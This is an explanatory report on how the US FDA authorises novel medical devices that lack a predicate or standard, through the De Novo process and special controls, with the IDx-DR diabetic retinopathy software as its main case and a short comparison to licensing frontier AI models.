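# Approving novel AI systems when no predicate product or standard exists

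## Predicates, device classes and licences

Many safety regulators decide whether a company may sell a new product by comparing it with one already on the market or with a published technical standard. When neither exists, the regulator has to work out what could go wrong, how much evidence is enough and which rules the maker should follow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with medical devices of this kind since 1976 and has had a procedure for them, the De Novo request, since 1997. A regulator licensing the most capable AI systems, as some have proposed, would face a similar problem.

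Under the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2025), most ordinary electronic thermometers no longer need FDA review before sale, but patches that stick to a patient's skin and measure temperature continuously still do. The maker of a new patch compares it with a similar thermometer already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The maker describes the differences and supplies test results where they matter. In a letter, FDA (2016) permitted the sale of one electronic thermometer, the Withings Thermo, after a comparison of this kind.

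IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, had no such basis for comparison. The disease damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. No doctor has to read the images. It was the first autonomous AI system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its output with gradings from a specialist reading centre. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621 (89.5%).

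Those figures are hard to judge without a pass mark, and no older device existed to provide one. The trial's pass marks were 85% for detecting the disease and 82.5% for correctly identifying patients without it, and the company had discussed both with the FDA beforehand. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's published summary of the case, attributes them to expected enrolment and "prespecified regulatory requirements". The FDA authorised the software on 11 April 2018.

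### The 1976 law and its three classes

Both devices come under the Medical Device Amendments, which Congress enacted on 28 May 1976. The law required the FDA to sort every type of device then on the market into one of three classes, with advice from panels of outside experts. A device's class depends on how much control the FDA needs over it to have "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective.

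Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the FDA judges a device for the people it is meant for and under the conditions of use on its label, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. So a device need not be harmless. The FDA judges it only for its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it, and this also determines what the maker has to test.

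Class I holds devices for which general controls are enough. These controls apply to all three classes and require makers to register their premises, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice, keep records and report problems. They also prohibit makers from selling adulterated or misleadingly labelled goods. One Class I device in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, is the Haidinger brush, which tests vision by showing the patient two brush-like images. Its maker can sell it without prior review.

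Class II is for devices that general controls alone cannot make safe enough, but that the FDA knows enough about to write special controls, which are binding requirements for that one type of device. Thermometers are in class II, and so is the type of retinal software that began with IDx-DR. The 1976 law relied on performance standards for this class. In 1990 Congress added other measures, such as patient registries and monitoring after sale.

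A device belongs in class III if the available information is too limited to show that general or special controls would suffice, and if the device also supports or sustains life, matters substantially for preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Devices in this class typically need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review.

The statute classifies devices as much by what the regulator knows as by risk, so the common description of the classes as low, medium and high risk is a fair but incomplete shorthand. A life-supporting device can be in class II if the FDA can identify requirements that control its hazards. A device the FDA knows little about can be in class I if it has no important health role and presents no potential unreasonable risk.

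A maker seeking premarket approval must prove its case without relying on another maker's product. The statute normally requires well-controlled investigations, including clinical studies where appropriate, from which qualified experts can fairly conclude that the device will do what its maker claims. The FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence if it is sufficient.

The more common route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it intends to start selling, and may not sell until the FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" to a predicate. The new device then joins the predicate's class and is subject to the same requirements. The FDA's 2014 guidance to makers and reviewers, *The 510(k) Program*, describes this standard as comparative, whereas premarket approval requires an independent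 demonstration of safety and effectiveness. When the FDA clears a device, it relies partly on its earlier judgement of the predicate. An older count in Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* put clearances at 98% of the devices that needed review before sale, and premarket approval and a variant of it at about 2%.

### The two questions of substantial equivalence

A reviewer first asks whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If it does, and its technology differs significantly, the reviewer asks whether the difference raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. The statute defines a significant difference as a change in materials, design, energy source or other features. If the difference raises no different questions, the maker still has to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already lawfully on the market, using clinical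 or scientific data if the FDA thinks them necessary.

A new device can have the "same intended use" as an older one without being for exactly the same conditions. The FDA gives the example of a metal plate for long bones broken either in the middle or at the ends. One older plate is for breaks in the middle and another is for breaks at the ends, but all three have the same intended use, which is to hold a broken long bone in place. A new group of patients or a new disease changes the intended use only when it may affect safety or effectiveness in a way that comparison with the older device cannot properly assess. Findings of a new intended use are fairly rare, and accounted for about one in ten of the FDA's refusals to find equivalence, according to its 2014 guidance.

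The label normally determines a device's intended use. As an exception, if the FDA concludes that people are reasonably likely to use the device for another purpose and that this could cause harm, it can require the maker to add a statement about that use to the label.

To illustrate the question about technology, suppose a company wants to sell a knee implant with a new coating, and its predicate is a knee implant with a different coating. The chemistry has changed, but a reviewer would still ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether it affects how firmly the implant holds. The new coating therefore raises no different questions, and the reviewer moves on to the test data. The more the two devices differ, the more evidence the company must provide, though by statute the FDA may request only the minimum that would support a finding.

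A maker cannot use one product as the predicate for its device's purpose and a second product, with a different purpose, as the predicate for its technology. The FDA calls this a "split predicate". The rule prevents software such as IDx-DR from relying on the retinal cameras already on the market, because a camera takes a picture and leaves the diagnosis to whoever reads it, while the software is meant to detect the disease. Software that works without a doctor also raises a new safety question, which is how often it will miss the disease in a patient who is then sent home.

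How strictly to read the test was a matter of judgement from the beginning. The House committee that reported on the 1976 law wanted a narrow reading where safety or effectiveness was at stake and a looser one where differences between devices affected neither. The FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, an internal memorandum since replaced, quotes the committee's passage at length.

If a device fails for lack of data, the maker may run more tests and apply again. More data will not help if the device fails because it has no predicate, has a new intended use, or uses technology that raises different questions. In those cases, the device goes into class III.

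### Class III by default

The statute also places any device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 in class III, unless it is substantially equivalent to a suitable existing device or the FDA has put it in class I or II by a separate decision. The U.S. Code's *Premarket approval* section requires an approved application before anyone may sell a class III device, with narrow exemptions.

Automatic placement in class III does not depend on a device's actual risk. When the FDA classifies a device on its merits, it uses class III only if information about the device is limited and the stakes are high. The automatic rule covers any new device with no predicate, so a harmless device that works in an unfamiliar way is put in the same class as an unproven heart implant.

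The rule makes sense as a safety measure because a regulator cannot list in advance the dangers of products that nobody has invented. Under the rule it does not need to, because a new product stays off the market unless the FDA acts, and the maker has to come forward with evidence. If new products were instead lawful until somebody showed that they were dangerous, the FDA would be looking for hazards after patients had been exposed to them.

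Full premarket approval is a heavy burden for a novel low-risk device that general or special controls could handle, and its maker may reasonably decide that the product is not worth pursuing. Competitors are also burdened, because they have no class I or II device of that type to compare theirs with. Congress created the De Novo request as an alternative for devices of low to moderate risk. In the rule that sets out the procedure, FDA (2021) said one aim was to spare the agency and industry needless spending on premarket approval for devices that lesser controls could make reasonably safe. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, if the agency declines a request, the device remains in class III and its maker may not sell it.

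The FDA can also move a device from class III to a lower class later, once it knows more. In March 2026, its *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* moved two kinds of instrument that help physicians assess skin lesions for cancer to class II, where new versions need only clearance.

### A missing predicate and a missing standard

A predicate is another product, whereas a technical standard is a document, usually from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that specifies how to test a kind of product and often what result it should reach. A product that lacks one often, but not always, lacks the other.

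Some thermometers have a predicate but are only partly covered by standards. For ordinary electronic thermometers, the FDA recognises several standards from ISO and from ASTM, another standards body. The characteristics that make these thermometers safe are well known, and in 2025 the FDA decided that it no longer had to review each new model, provided that the maker tests it properly, for instance against those standards. Patches and wall-mounted infrared thermometers also have predicates, but the FDA kept the review for them, partly because their newer technology may need tests that the standards do not contain. An infrared kiosk, for example, stays in one place, photographs the person's face and relies on a single sensor.

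IDx-DR had no predicate, but eye specialists already had an established scale for grading retinopathy and a reading centre experienced in applying it. There was therefore an accepted way to determine which patients had the disease, but how often the software had to agree with that determination was still undecided.

### Licences and frontier models

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that is otherwise unlawful. It can apply to a company, as a banking licence does, or to an activity or a single product, and it usually carries conditions. Under approval regulation, nobody may sell a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator has accepted test evidence about it. The FDA's rules for devices that need review before sale are approval regulation, whether the evidence is a comparison with a predicate or a full set of clinical trials.

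A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and carrying out office work. A model at the frontier this year may be well behind it the next. Some legislators and researchers want various forms of approval regulation for such models.

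Developers already sell frontier models, and a legislature could declare these acceptable predicates, as Congress did in 1976 for medical devices already on the market, but comparing a new model with them would provide little evidence of safety. No US regulator has found that any earlier frontier model offers reasonable assurance of safety, so finding a new one equally safe would not establish that it is safe enough. A more capable model may also raise questions that hardly arose for its predecessor, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in computer systems without human help, and a 510(k) comparison fails on differences of this kind. Developers test their models and set their own thresholds, but no agreed standard specifies how safe a frontier model must be or which test results would show it. For IDx-DR, the FDA and the company had to settle a pass mark on a scale that doctors already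 accepted, whereas for many of the harms that worry people about frontier models, the regulator would have to settle the scale as well.

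## How the De Novo process classifies a device with no predicate

The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 gave makers a way out of automatic class III by adding section 513(f)(2) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, the FDA looks at a new type of device afresh (*de novo* in Latin) and decides which class it belongs in. According to the FDA's guidance on the procedure, *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021), Congress was concerned with devices that were in class III only because they were new. The procedure is not open to types of device that the FDA has deliberately put in class III because of their risks.

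### Changes to the law since 1997

Under the original procedure, a maker could make a De Novo request only after the FDA had refused its application for 510(k) clearance, and it had to do so within 30 days of the refusal. A company that knew its device had no predicate still had to pick an existing device, write up a comparison and wait for the refusal.

Neuronetics' device, which treats depression with magnetic pulses to the brain, reached the market through the De Novo process. Its randomised trial had a negative result, and the FDA refused clearance. According to *Left to Their Own Devices*, a critical article from 2010, Neuronetics then made a De Novo request for a modified use that it had identified by re-analysing the trial data. The article called that analysis questionable. It counted 52 devices that had come through the De Novo process by then.

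In 2012 Congress allowed makers who concluded that no predicate existed to submit a De Novo request directly, without first having a 510(k) submission refused. Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024), in *Beyond the 510(k)*, found that the process brought ten or fewer devices a year to market before the change and more than 20 a year from 2013 to 2022. From 2017 to August 2023, 97% came through direct requests. They argue that the old rule may also have held back invention, because a refusal could leave a low-risk device facing premarket approval, which gave makers a reason to stay close to existing products, or at least to describe their devices that way.

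Congress dropped the 30-day limit in 2016, but the statute was still vague about what a request should contain. The FDA published nonbinding guidance in 2017, but some requests still arrived without crucial data, according to the agency's 2018 proposal for binding rules, *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process*. The final rule of 2021, in force since January 2022, lists the required contents and allows the agency to refuse an incomplete request before reviewers spend time on it.

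### From first meeting to decision

A maker can start with a pre-submission, a request for the FDA's early comments. This step is optional, but the agency strongly recommends it, ideally once the maker has settled the device's intended use and main design features. The maker proposes a class, lists the risks it has found and how it would control them, and describes its planned studies and performance targets. It can ask whether the FDA sees other risks, whether a trial's comparison group is suitable, and which controls the agency is likely to want. If there is no older product to provide a performance threshold, as with IDx-DR, the maker can use this stage to learn what the FDA would expect before paying for a trial.

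The maker also has to search the FDA's databases for a predicate, list the closest regulations, clearances and approvals, and explain why its device does not fit any of them. The FDA does its own search during the review. If it finds a likely predicate, it declines the request, and the maker normally has to seek 510(k) clearance. If a device of the same type already has premarket approval, the maker has to ask the FDA to reclassify that type.

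In the request, the maker recommends class I or class II and justifies the choice. It must summarise every probable risk to health that it knows of, or reasonably should know of, and propose a way to reduce each one through general controls or a special control. A maker that does not understand its device well enough to do this is not ready to submit a De Novo request. The maker must also describe the device's working parts and the other ways of diagnosing or treating the condition, and supply the protocols and results of its laboratory tests and any clinical studies. Some commenters on the 2021 rule wanted to limit the contents to information that a maker could reasonably obtain. FDA refused, because a maker may know of a relevant study that it cannot obtain but that the agency may be better able to access.

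The FDA first checks that the request is complete, which should take no more than 15 days. If the agency misses that deadline, the request goes forward anyway. During the substantive review that follows, reviewers can ask for more information in a letter that pauses the review clock. The maker then has 180 days to answer every point, with no extensions. The FDA may also inspect a trial site if the results look physiologically improbable, or a factory if, for example, the maker uses a new sterilisation method with little published evidence. It expects to carry out inspections for only a small percentage of requests.

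If the FDA grants the request, the maker may start selling the device immediately. The order also creates a new device type, with a regulation that describes it and sets its class and any special controls. The device then becomes a predicate for later products. One commenter on the 2021 rule suggested granting requests before working out the special controls. The FDA rejected the idea because class II devices need those controls to be reasonably safe and effective, and a grant allows the first device to be sold and later ones to use it as a predicate.

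The FDA declines a request if general and special controls would not be enough, if the data are too limited to tell, or if the probable benefits do not outweigh the probable risks. It gives its reasons in writing, and the device stays in class III. The maker can then apply for premarket approval, or collect more evidence and submit a new De Novo request.

### What reasonable assurance means

The FDA's regulations define reasonable assurance separately for safety and effectiveness. A device meets the safety standard when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh any probable risks when it is used for its intended use under the stated conditions, with adequate directions and warnings. It meets the effectiveness standard when such evidence shows that it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for.

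Valid scientific evidence includes well-controlled trials, partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant experience with a device already on sale. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not count. How much evidence the FDA needs depends on the device, its conditions of use, its warnings and other restrictions, and how much experience people have with it. When a commenter asked for a more flexible standard for lower-risk devices, the FDA replied that the definition was already flexible enough.

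Under the FDA's guidance on weighing benefits against risks, reviewers consider how large, likely and lasting the benefit is, and how severe, frequent and lasting the harms are. For a diagnostic device, harm includes the consequences of a wrong result, such as a missed disease or unnecessary treatment. Reviewers also consider what other treatments exist, how patients regard the trade-off, and whether measures such as training or warnings would reduce the risk. The guidance contains no formula for combining these factors, so reviewers must use their judgement.

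The FDA also considers the strength of the evidence. It may accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks if the device treats a rare condition that has no other treatment. The certainty of safety needed for reasonable assurance therefore varies between devices. A device can also meet the standard despite making some errors. For example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR even though the software had missed some patients in its trial.

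One commenter objected that some class II devices, especially implants, could save or threaten a patient's life and belonged in class III. The FDA answered that the statute required it to put a device in class II if general and special controls were enough. Anyone who objects to a particular De Novo grant therefore has to show that the controls are inadequate.

### Requests, grants and review times

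FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives the latest official figures. They cover the agency's main device centre up to 30 June 2026 and group requests by the fiscal year in which they arrived. A fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The time to a decision includes the days makers spent answering questions.

| Fiscal year | Received | Accepted for review | Granted | Declined | Withdrawn or deleted | Pending | Average days to decision |
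|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96 | 83 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 0 | 270 |
| 2024 | 78 | 72 | 29 | 18 | 25 | 0 | 248 |
| 2025 | 68 | 62 | 28 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 278 |
| 2026 (nine months) | 48 | 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41 | 110 |

The De Novo requests from 2023 and 2024 give the clearest picture of outcomes because none are pending. The FDA accepted 155 of them for review, granted 66 (43%) and declined 36. The other 53 ended without a ruling because the maker withdrew the request or the FDA closed the file, as it does when a maker fails to answer in time. The FDA therefore granted 65% of the requests it ruled on. Its radiology office found substantial equivalence in 98% of the 510(k) applications that it received in those two years and ruled on.

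Requests have become more complete. The share that failed the first check fell from 30% in 2023 to 11% in 2025 and 7% in the first nine months of 2026. Since October 2025, makers have had to use an electronic template that largely automates the check.

The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide a De Novo request, but the agency's performance goal is 150 days, not counting time when the request is on hold. The FDA aimed to decide 70% of requests received from 2023 to 2025 within that time, and the target rises to 80% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. So far, it has decided at least 92% of each year's completed requests in time. Makers wait much longer than 150 days in total, since the 2025 requests already decided spent an average of 132 days with the FDA and 146 days with the maker.

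The average De Novo review time fell from 651 days for requests received in 2009 to 186 days for those received in 2013, then rose to 369 days for 2021 and was 277 days for 2025. The FDA calculated these averages by comparing each year's requests at the same stage of completion. The 2025 figure is between the averages for the other two pathways in the first half of 2026, which MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported as about 156 days for 510(k) clearance and 599 days for original premarket approval.

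Makers have paid a fee for De Novo requests since October 2017. The statute sets the standard fee at 30% of the fee for premarket approval, and the 510(k) fee at 4.5%. A maker with a new type of device therefore pays almost seven times as much as one with a predicate, not counting the cost of any trial. One commenter asked for a lower fee for devices that seemed to belong in class I, but the FDA said only Congress could change the amount.

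### The clinical evidence behind the grants

In *Clinical Evidence Supporting FDA Clearance of First-of-a-Kind Therapeutic Devices*, Johnston, Dhruva and colleagues (2020) examined the clinical evidence behind De Novo requests that the FDA had granted. They covered all 63 moderate-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA authorised through De Novo from 2011 to 2019 and for which it had published a decision summary. Ten were implants, and none were life-sustaining. For each device, they looked for a pivotal study, the main clinical trial supporting a request, and checked whether it had met its targets.

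Twelve of the 63 devices had no pivotal study. Their makers relied on smaller feasibility studies, published research on similar devices, or data from countries where the device was already on sale. The other 51 had a total of 54 pivotal studies, and 57% of these were randomised and 43% blinded. The median study enrolled about 112 patients. For devices other than implants, the median follow-up for the main measures of effectiveness was one month.

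Seventeen of the studies, supporting 15 devices, missed at least one primary effectiveness target. Of the 63 devices, 27 (43%) had no pivotal study or had one that missed such a target. The FDA granted these requests for reasons such as success on another primary target, a post-trial analysis that suggested a benefit, or a lower risk than drugs for the same condition.

One of the 15 was a device that protects the brain from debris while doctors replace a heart valve through a catheter. Its pivotal study met only one of two criteria for reducing new brain lesions. The FDA granted the request in June 2017, Medicare agreed to pay extra for the device, and hospitals adopted it quickly. Later research on its use in practice found no significant reduction in strokes.

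A device that misses a target may still be useful. The FDA has authorised weight-management software and a catheter that opens a heart valve through De Novo, and it would make little sense to demand the same evidence for both. The pivotal studies met all 27 primary safety targets, and makers recalled only six of the 63 devices, none in the most serious category. But recalls are a poor test of effectiveness, because a device can work as designed and still not help anyone.

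The FDA required a postmarket study to fill the gaps for only one of the 63 devices, a powered exoskeleton that helps people with weak or paralysed limbs to walk. The maker later recalled it after reports of injuries to patients' lower legs.

Johnston and colleagues left out diagnostic devices because makers usually test these against a reference standard, so their 43% figure does not apply to software like IDx-DR. But it shows that reasonable assurance, as the FDA applies it, can require less than success in a trial.

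### Who pays for going first

The first maker of a new device type pays for the research and the higher fee, and goes through the longer review. Its competitors can then use its device as a predicate. A commenter on the 2021 rule proposed a "safe harbor" of several years during which they could not, arguing that immediate copying put patients at risk and failed to reward innovation. FDA replied that under the statute a device classified through De Novo becomes a predicate with no waiting period.

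Johnston and colleagues found that rival companies had obtained clearance for devices based on 16 of the 63 in their sample, and the median time to the first rival clearance was only 364 days. Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical evidence, so these rivals may have avoided the largest cost, that of producing such evidence.

If two companies have De Novo requests for the same type of device under review and the FDA grants one, it will decline the other. The second company can reuse its data in a 510(k) application, but it must then prove equivalence to its rival's device and meet any special controls in the order granting the rival's request.

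The best evidence on the disadvantages of going first comes from high-risk devices, which take a different route from De Novo. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first entrants spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in regulatory approval than those that followed. By a rough calculation, a delay of that length costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers, according to *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, Smith School of Business's summary of the research.

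The 34% figure does not apply directly to De Novo. Later entrants go through the same kind of review as the first under premarket approval, but usually a shorter one after a De Novo grant, so the gap between first and later entrants may well be wider. Aboy and colleagues put the average time at 338 days for De Novo and 150 for 510(k) clearance. However, the 510(k) average includes many minor variations on old products, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much time a later entrant saves.

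Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and the Smith School's summary attributes the delay to regulatory uncertainty. If the same is true of De Novo, the first maker waits longer partly because the FDA has to work out what to ask of a new kind of device. A pre-submission may shorten the delay by settling some of those questions early. Later makers can read the answers in the published order.

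The first company to bring a type of device through De Novo can also gain an advantage, depending on the special controls. If it has run a large trial, it can argue that every later device of that type should need one too. Apple tested its electrocardiogram app for the Apple Watch on 602 people, and the resulting regulation requires clinical testing of later apps. Aboy and colleagues warn that a company with an exceptionally large dataset could push the required accuracy of an algorithm above what its competitors can achieve. It could also try to tie the requirements to technology it has patented. A rival would then have to choose between effectively admitting infringement and failing to show equivalence. Aboy and colleagues advise the FDA to check that the controls a maker proposes are necessary for safety and effectiveness.

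### Requests that never become public

Almost everything outsiders know about De Novo decisions comes from successful requests, for which the FDA has published orders and decision summaries since 2010. Before granting a request, the FDA may not reveal that it exists unless the maker has already done so, because the agency treats a company's plan to sell a device as confidential business information. This restriction never ends for declined requests. The FDA says it also does not post its notices of withdrawal.

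The public database can mislead readers about how often De Novo requests succeed, because it covers only devices that came to market. Aboy and colleagues describe their 374 cases from 1997 to 2023 as "requests" and report that 371 of them led to a new product code, which could be mistaken for an almost perfect success rate. In fiscal year 2023 alone, the FDA received 96 requests and granted 37 of them.

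Johnston and colleagues could likewise study only devices that the FDA had authorised. Their work shows how weak the evidence behind a grant can be, but not whether the FDA declined similar devices with equally weak evidence. A maker preparing a request has the same difficulty, because it can read what evidence was enough for earlier devices but will rarely find an example of evidence that the FDA judged insufficient.

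## How special controls turn listed risks into requirements

A De Novo order sets the rules for every later device of the same type, and most of those rules are special controls. The U.S. Code defines special controls as those that provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness where general controls alone cannot. It lists performance standards, postmarket surveillance, patient registries, guidelines, recommendations and "other appropriate actions". A performance standard sets requirements for a device's construction, performance or testing. Under postmarket surveillance, the maker collects safety data after sale, and a registry records which patients received the device. The last item allows requirements that the statute does not name, such as tests before sale, warnings on the label and training for users.

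General controls apply whatever the product does. For example, no maker may sell a device that is dangerous when people use it as the label suggests. A special control deals with a known hazard of one type of device.

A special control written into a regulation binds everyone who sells that type of device, whereas the conditions that the FDA can attach when it approves a single class III device, such as a limit on who may use it, bind only that device's maker. The distinction is less clear for postmarket surveillance. The statute lists it as a special control, but the FDA imposes it through orders to individual makers, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review of the 510(k) system by an Institute of Medicine expert committee.

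A maker can normally choose whether to follow a technical standard from a body such as ISO, though it may claim to meet an FDA-recognised standard only if its device conforms in every respect. Special controls are compulsory, but some let the maker choose the method. For certain older device types, the special control is a guidance document. Under FDA's *Class II Special Controls Documents*, a maker must address the risks identified in the guidance but may use a different method from the one it describes.

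The 1976 law relied on performance standards for class II devices, but the FDA proved unable to produce them. Since 1990, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the agency has had to include a performance standard among a device's special controls only if it decides that one is necessary. By 2011, only about 15% of class II device types had any special controls. The Institute of Medicine asked what it meant for public health if the FDA relied on general controls alone for class II devices, for which those controls are by definition not enough. De Novo orders avoid this problem for new class II types because the FDA must identify the special controls before granting the request.

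### From a table of risks to a regulation

The main part of a De Novo order is a two-column table that lists the risks to health from that type of device and the measures that reduce each risk. The FDA finalizes the table, starting from the maker's proposals, and turns the measures into a regulation.

FDA's *Classification of the Negative Pressure Wound Therapy Device* (2021) turns risks listed in a table into requirements for a powered pump that applies suction to a wound to reduce complications. The table pairs "adverse tissue reaction" with an evaluation of biocompatibility, so the regulation requires makers to demonstrate that the parts touching the patient are biocompatible. For complications caused by using the pump incorrectly, the table lists clinical data, usability testing and labelling. Under the regulation, makers must show that the intended users can operate the pump correctly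 after reading only the instructions. If patients will use it at home, the label must also explain when to contact a healthcare professional.

A later pump belongs to this device type only if it complies with the special controls. Otherwise it goes into class III automatically, so a competitor cannot use the first pump as a predicate without meeting the same controls.

The controls apply from the date of the FDA's letter granting the request, but the agency can take years to add them to the Code of Federal Regulations. It granted the request for IDx-DR in April 2018 and published the regulation in January 2022 (*Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device*, 2022). By then, it had cleared a competing product, EyeArt, under the same regulation number, as an August 2020 letter on Innolitics shows.

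The FDA also writes special controls when it moves an existing device type down from class III, as it did for instruments that help physicians assess skin lesions (FDA, 2026).

### What the FDA required of IDx-DR

IDx-DR has a narrow intended use. Healthcare providers may use it to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. At the time of the order, they could use it with only one camera, the Topcon NW400. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the software gives the doctor one of two results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months. According to the label, staff should retest or refer the patient immediately if the images are too poor for a result.

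The decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces in full, lists three risks. It attributes false positives and false negatives to failures in the diagnostic algorithm or the software around it.

| Risk to health | Measures to reduce it |
|---|---|
| A false positive result leads to unnecessary medical procedures | Clinical performance testing; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; a protocol for technical changes |
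| A false negative result delays further evaluation or treatment | The same measures, plus labelling |
| The operator fails to provide images of the required quality | Labelling; training; human factors validation testing, which checks whether the intended users can operate the device |

The FDA turned these measures into six special controls, which now apply to all "retinal diagnostic software devices":

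1. **Software documentation.** The maker must analyse the hazards, describe the algorithms fully and specify the minimum quality of camera. It also needs a process for managing cybersecurity flaws and measures for component failures that could lead to a wrong report.
2. **Clinical data.** Tests under the expected conditions of use must measure how often the software detects the disease when it is present (sensitivity) and how often it gives a negative result when it is absent (specificity). They must also measure what share of positive and negative results are correct. The maker must give a confidence interval for each figure and assess how far results vary with the user and the camera.
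3. **Training.** The maker must provide a programme that teaches users to take and process good images.
4. **Human factors testing.** The maker must test how the training affects users' performance.
5. **A protocol for changes.** This must describe how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
6. **Labelling.** The label must explain how to obtain good images and summarise the clinical results and the population tested. It must warn that the software is not for detecting other diseases, that it provides only a screening diagnosis and patients need follow-up care, and that it does not treat the disease.

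None of the six controls requires postmarket surveillance or a patient registry, although the statute permits both.

### The trial behind the order

IDx, the company that made the software, ran its trial from January to July 2017. The staff who operated the system at the ten primary care sites had never photographed an eye before and received one four-hour training session. At the same visit, a certified photographer took more detailed images of each patient with a different camera. Three readers at the specialist centre graded those images without seeing the software's output. A contractor locked the software before the trial and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final.

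Abràmoff and colleagues give two sets of performance figures for the software. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or lower and a specificity of 77.5% or lower. The better-known, stricter thresholds of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity were the alternative hypotheses, the levels of performance assumed in planning the trial. The results below include the trial's planned statistical adjustments.

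| Measure | Level to rule out | Preset threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software passed the formal test on both measures, and both results exceeded the preset thresholds. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial does not show that the software would detect at least 85% of cases in the wider population.

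Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 are missing from these results. The reading centre could not grade 40 of them, and the software could not produce a result for the other 33, ten of whom had more than mild retinopathy. If the reading centre had graded those 40 and disagreed with the software every time, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the threshold but still above the level the trial had to rule out.

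The software missed 25 patients, most of whom did not have the most dangerous forms of the disease. It detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs were judged to show sight-threatening retinopathy. In a separate consistency test, 24 people each went through the procedure ten times with different operators and cameras, and 23 got the same result every time.

The FDA concluded that the benefits of earlier detection outweighed the risk of missed cases. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening might find what the first one missed, and patients should be seeing an eye specialist every year anyway. The second reason is weaker than it looks because fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which Abràmoff and colleagues cite as a reason for screening in primary care. The patients who benefit most from the software are therefore among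 the least likely to see a specialist who could catch its mistakes.

Doctors also miss cases. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when measured against the same grading scale. 87% looks good by comparison, but the figures come from separate studies, and the lead author of the paper comparing them was a shareholder and director of IDx.

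### Requirements without a pass mark

The regulation that came out of this order requires the kinds of test that IDx had done but sets no minimum scores. IDx trained its operators for four hours, and the FDA now requires "a training program" of no stated length. In its human factors test, IDx aimed for untrained staff to capture four usable images from at least 80% of people, but the regulation sets no such percentage. It also omits the 85% and 82.5% thresholds and the size of the trial.

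Three other regulations require makers to measure or report results but set no limits on them. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* requires the maker of a device that detects misaligned eyes to assess its sensitivity and specificity against a clearly defined reference standard. Controls that the FDA published in August 2025 for software that measures iron in the liver require tests of bias and precision, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations. The suction pump's maker has to report wound complication rates.

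A maker could therefore find that its product has poor sensitivity, report the result with a proper confidence interval and still comply with the wording of the clinical data control. The FDA would probably still refuse clearance, because it must also find the product as safe and effective as its predicate. The special controls set out what evidence the maker must submit, and reviewers decide whether that evidence is good enough by comparing the product with its predicate.

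When the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR in June 2022, its "diagnosability" was 95.18%, against 96.35% for the original, according to Innolitics. The drop was small and may not matter to patients, but the regulation sets no limit on how large a drop is acceptable, so the comparison leaves room for judgement.

The amount of evidence can vary too. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS, another retinal product, in 2022. Its trial had 531 participants, and Innolitics lists 57 people with more than mild retinopathy in one of the main analyses, compared with 198 in the IDx-DR trial. At a sensitivity of about 87%, a sample of 57 gives a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, and 198 gives about five. The regulation requires the maker to report this uncertainty but doesn't limit how large it can be.

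The regulation has no minimum score, for good reasons. The device type covers software for any retinal disease, and a suitable score for detecting diabetic retinopathy might be far too low for a condition that blinds people within days. Scores also depend on how the maker runs the test. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same images that the software analysed. Sensitivity was 87% in the clinic, where novices took the photographs and the reading centre had better images than the software did. If the regulation set a pass mark without specifying the comparison, makers would have an incentive to choose an easy test.

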